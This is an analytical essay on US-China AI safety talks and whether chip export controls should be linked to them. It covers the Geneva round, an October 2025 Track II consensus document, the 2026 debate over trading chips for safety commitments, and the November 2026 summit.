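China put its North America department in charge of the talks instead of the arms control department, which normally negotiates on AI governance. Geopolitechs, written by a former international lawyer, took this as a sign that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady relations with Washington, much like earlier talks on climate change.

Americans noticed the same thing and were less pleased. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, that the United States brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. The list of Chinese ministries suggests this is too simple, since several of them regulate AI, but it doesn't show whether they sent engineers or diplomats.

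Chips also came up because Chinese participants often treated access to them as a safety issue. In 2024, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs, most Chinese experts worried more about China's right to develop AI, including the reach of American controls, than about the catastrophic misuse that concerned the Americans. Two years later, the newsletter still listed US chip restrictions among the subjects Chinese policymakers and companies focused on when discussing AI safety.

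The Chinese word 安全 (*ānquán*) means both "safety" and "security", so an unreliable supply of processors can count as an *ānquán* problem. In English, raising chip supply in a discussion of AI safety looks like a change of subject, because losing a supplier is a serious problem for a company but doesn't make its AI harder to control. A shortage of processors might lead a Chinese laboratory to cut back on safety testing, which would connect the two subjects directly, but Geopolitechs does not report anyone making that argument.

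There is little evidence that chip controls caused the failure of the Geneva talks. American officials had said beforehand that they expected no concrete agreement. The Fudan researchers write that the second round never reached the agenda after Trump returned to office, and Geopolitechs describes his administration as unenthusiastic about the idea. Trump's return does not explain why there was no second round in the eight months after Geneva when Biden was still president. During that time the United States held a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China.

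### The October 2025 consensus agreement

While official talks were frozen, an unofficial US-China group discussed both chips and AI risk in one week. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025) is the agreement from the eighth round of these talks, held in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025. The committee organised them with the China-U.S. Green Fund, an investment fund.

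| Field | Chinese delegates |
|---|---|
| Trade and finance | Xu Lin, the delegation leader and chairman of the Green Fund; Tu Xinquan, University of International Business and Economics; Wang Hongmei, a bank director |
| Chip and electronics industry | Wang Junjie, China Semiconductor Industry Association; Li Wei of NSIG, which makes silicon wafers; Peng Lihui and Hao Yeli, China Electronics Chamber of Commerce |
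| Engineering and computing | Cai Yimao, dean of Peking University's School of Integrated Circuits; Gong Ke, director of a national institute for AI strategy; Qu Qiang, Shenzhen Institute of Advanced Technology |
| AI governance, law and cybersecurity | Xiao Qian and Liang Zheng, Tsinghua; Wang Chunhui, Zhejiang University; Xu Peixi, Communication University of China; Wen Zhumu, 801 Institute of Cyberspace Security |

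The delegates wanted both countries to move from broad semiconductor restrictions to permits for chips whose uses don't affect national security. A joint technical group would clarify the criteria for export licences and create a process for removing companies and technologies from the control lists. Rare earths would have a separate but similar system. The delegates also asked both governments to let markets guide investment in chips and avoid building excess capacity, and asked Washington to ease visas for Chinese chip and AI researchers attending conferences.

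The permit idea faces BIS's old objection that officials often can't tell civilian buyers from military ones. The delegates suggested using technology to trace supply chains. Tracing could show that a processor had reached a particular data centre, but not what it was calculating there.

On AI, they recommended:

- official talks on safety and security, concentrating on test methods that work in both countries;
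- a promise not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure;
- joint support for "red lines" at the United Nations, with countries such as Britain, Canada and Singapore joining discussions of extreme risks;
- joint research in less sensitive fields such as healthcare, and talks on the data used to train models;
- a high-level dialogue on loss of control between leading laboratories and safety experts.

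The delegates wanted a loss-of-control dialogue "that is not subject to bilateral pressures". The agreement doesn't define those pressures, but its chapter on official talks lists semiconductors among the competitive issues that make engagement difficult. None of the AI recommendations depends on the chip recommendations. The Chinese delegates, including a representative of the chip industry, therefore asked for both looser controls and talks on the gravest AI risks, without making one conditional on the other.

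This is the best evidence of Chinese support for separating at least one AI risk from chips, but it has weaknesses. The document records a group's consensus, so nobody can tell whether Wang Junjie cared about loss of control or just accepted a paragraph that the Tsinghua scholars wanted. The American delegation also wasn't typical, and people who want more trade in chips can agree fairly easily to discuss the subject. The retired admiral Dennis Blair led the delegation, which included Triolo, who has criticised the controls, and an executive from a technology industry association.

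The agreement is dated October 2025 but mentions an American levy on H200 sales, which Trump did not announce until December, so somebody revised the text later. Its prediction that Washington would allow exports of some chips below the leading edge may therefore have been written after Trump's announcement.

### The 2026 debate over trading chips for safety

When the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 6 May 2026 that the US and Chinese governments were considering AI talks, American specialists began debating how the talks would affect chip controls. The news site Domino Theory collected several of their views.

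Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, wanted Washington to consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact. He called them "an act of aggression" and thought the United States could compromise on them because they had failed to stop China from building powerful AI. This is the clearest case for making chip controls part of a bargain, and it comes from the American side, which would have to loosen them. But if the controls make so little difference to Chinese AI, lifting them is worth less to Beijing, which would have less reason to offer safety commitments in return.

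Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls under Biden, wanted to pair narrow safety talks with tighter controls. He argued that a larger American lead would let the United States write the AI rules it thought best and then press China to adopt them. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, also argued for tighter controls. It said that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will rush out products with less testing, and both governments will hesitate to regulate. Triolo replied that a strategy that publicly treats Chinese progress as illegitimate would make technical safety talks harder.

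Singer rejected any "chips for safety" deal and proposed limiting talks to extreme risks, starting with how to test for them. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings, 2026), MacCarthy and Schonander also propose excluding export controls from talks, along with open-source policy and access to American models. The two sides would exchange good technical practice but not negotiate.

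Some of the American caution came from the earlier talks in Geneva. One contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that critics expected Beijing to use any new talks as a pretext to complain about export controls. The contributor accepts that the critics might be right, but cites the 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons as a sign that narrow deals are possible.

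The critics' argument may have been out of date, because by 2026 Beijing seemed less interested in getting the chip controls eased. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, saying that the two sides "did not talk about chip export controls" at the May summit. The consultancy concluded that easing them was no longer a top Chinese priority. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) partly attributes this to China's push for self-sufficiency. But accounts of Greer's words differ. The Fudan researchers quote him as saying only that the controls were "not a major topic", and Trump said both that chips had come up and that they hadn't. China's own limits on H200 imports are firmer evidence that it wanted American processors less than before.

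The Fudan researchers still thought chips mattered for the AI dialogue. They wrote that China seemed willing to discuss AI safety and stable supply chains, but was unlikely to accept conditional licences as a substitute for fair market access. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and other commentators predicted in July that Washington would tighten its controls even as the two governments prepared to talk about AI.

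In September the two governments held their first AI session as part of their trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the same round covered tariffs and the extension of the trade truce. That truce includes the suspension of the 50 percent rule. Discussing these subjects in the same round doesn't prove that anyone traded concessions on one for concessions on another, but it makes such a trade easier to arrange than it would be in, say, talks between laboratory scientists.

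### Asking for joint safety while withholding chips

The analysts in Geopolitechs who distrusted American proposals relied on the argument that Washington cannot convince China it wants safety for both countries while denying China the means to develop AI. If China is not convinced, the argument goes, cooperation on AI risk will fail.

The claim about denial is too strong. Washington withholds the best processors and the tools to make them, but it has licensed the H200, which China itself then rationed. The top Chinese models have also narrowed their gap with American ones on benchmark scores, from 15 percent earlier in 2026 to about 3 percent by October, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in China Daily. These facts matter less than they seem to, because even a failed attempt at denial can damage trust.

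It is harder to show that denying China chips makes an American offer to cooperate on safety unbelievable. A government could want to stay ahead in AI and also sincerely fear an accident. Airlines compete for passengers and still share information about accidents, although they don't try to cut off each other's fuel. But American officials have given Beijing reasons for doubt. The Fudan researchers quote Bessent, who leads the American side on AI, as saying that the United States would put its own "best practices" and "values" into AI models and "roll those out to the world". A Chinese official might well ask whether the guardrails were meant to prevent accidents or to spread American rules.

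Some of the observers in Geopolitechs thought Washington tends to seek guardrails when its lead is small and rely on pressure when its lead is large. Bessent said the opposite, that the talks were possible because the United States was well ahead. Neither he nor the observers gave a figure for how big a lead has to be, so the offer of talks in May fits both explanations.

How much trust cooperation requires depends on what the two governments are trying to do. If American officials warned that a runaway AI agent was attacking Chinese hospitals, China could check its own networks, so the warning would be useful even from a rival. Joint testing of advanced models requires more trust, because a thorough test may need access to a model's weights, code and training data. Some Chinese experts told Geopolitechs that such tests could become a channel for spying on Chinese companies. Chip controls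 increase this fear, because a test showing that a Chinese model was dangerously capable could help justify further restrictions.

American supporters of talks have not made it easier to win over Chinese sceptics. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former US officials argue the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument makes sense for a sceptical Congress, but it describes almost exactly what the Chinese sceptics fear.

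The argument therefore applies to deep inspection of each other's models, but not to warnings or general exchanges about test methods. Even where it applies, selling chips may not restore the missing trust. Washington stopped H20 sales and allowed them again within months, and many Chinese observers doubt that any American commitment would survive Congress or the next election. Concessions that Washington couldn't take back, such as sales of advanced chipmaking machines, would be more convincing, but Washington is least likely to offer those. Americans similarly worry that in a trade, China would keep the chips whatever happened to its safety promises, and would probably use them to train more capable models.

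### Talking because the danger is shared

American experts usually answer the trust objection by arguing that a catastrophe that begins in one country will reach the other, and that neither can prevent it alone. Both countries, they say, have reason to talk whatever happens with chips.

The US and China share some AI dangers more than others. An engineered virus or a self-spreading cyberattack would cross borders, while a criminal attack on American banks might do China little harm. In 2024 Geopolitechs wrote that the world might still need concrete research to prove that the most extreme risks existed. That was a fair request, and some of the research has since come from China. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab ran its own tests for extreme risks, with results that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called similar to his company's. Chinese officials therefore no longer have to rely on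 an American company for evidence of these risks.

There is also a good case that neither country can manage the danger alone. If the United States restricted access to its strongest models and China did not, criminals could get equivalent ones from China, and vice versa. But Chinese companies have won users around the world by publishing models that anyone can download, so a rule against releasing dangerous ones would hurt them more than it would hurt American companies that mostly keep their best models private. This is a problem for MacCarthy and Schonander's narrow agenda, because Bessent's stated aim is to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and talks that exclude open-source policy would not address the easiest way for those actors to get them.

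The argument's last step, that all this holds under any chip policy, is the weakest. Anthropic and Triolo disagree about which chip policy would make AI safer, but both think the choice affects safety. Chip policy also changes what each government is willing to reveal. China has reason to join talks about a shared danger, but chip controls give it a reason to say less in them.

On 16 November 2026, as Trump set off for China, the Commerce Department released its rule on remote access to chips. According to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, so Bessent's department helped draft a chip control while he was preparing AI talks with China. The Chinese Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion" that went against the two countries' "common understandings" (Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns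 US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026)).

Xi still met Trump three days after the rule came out. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes both men as upbeat. Bessent then announced the agreement on human involvement in military decisions and told CNBC it had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said the H200 would remain the best chip China could buy, according to AsiaOne. Beijing had objected loudly to a chip control but had not made the summit or the agreement conditional on its removal.

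The summit is a poor guide to the working talks, however, because Xi was hosting an international gathering and had his own reasons to want it to go smoothly. The round of AI talks planned for November would be better evidence, but neither government has clearly confirmed that it took place. If China postponed it because of the new rule, it was linking the talks to chip controls, even if no Chinese official called it linkage.
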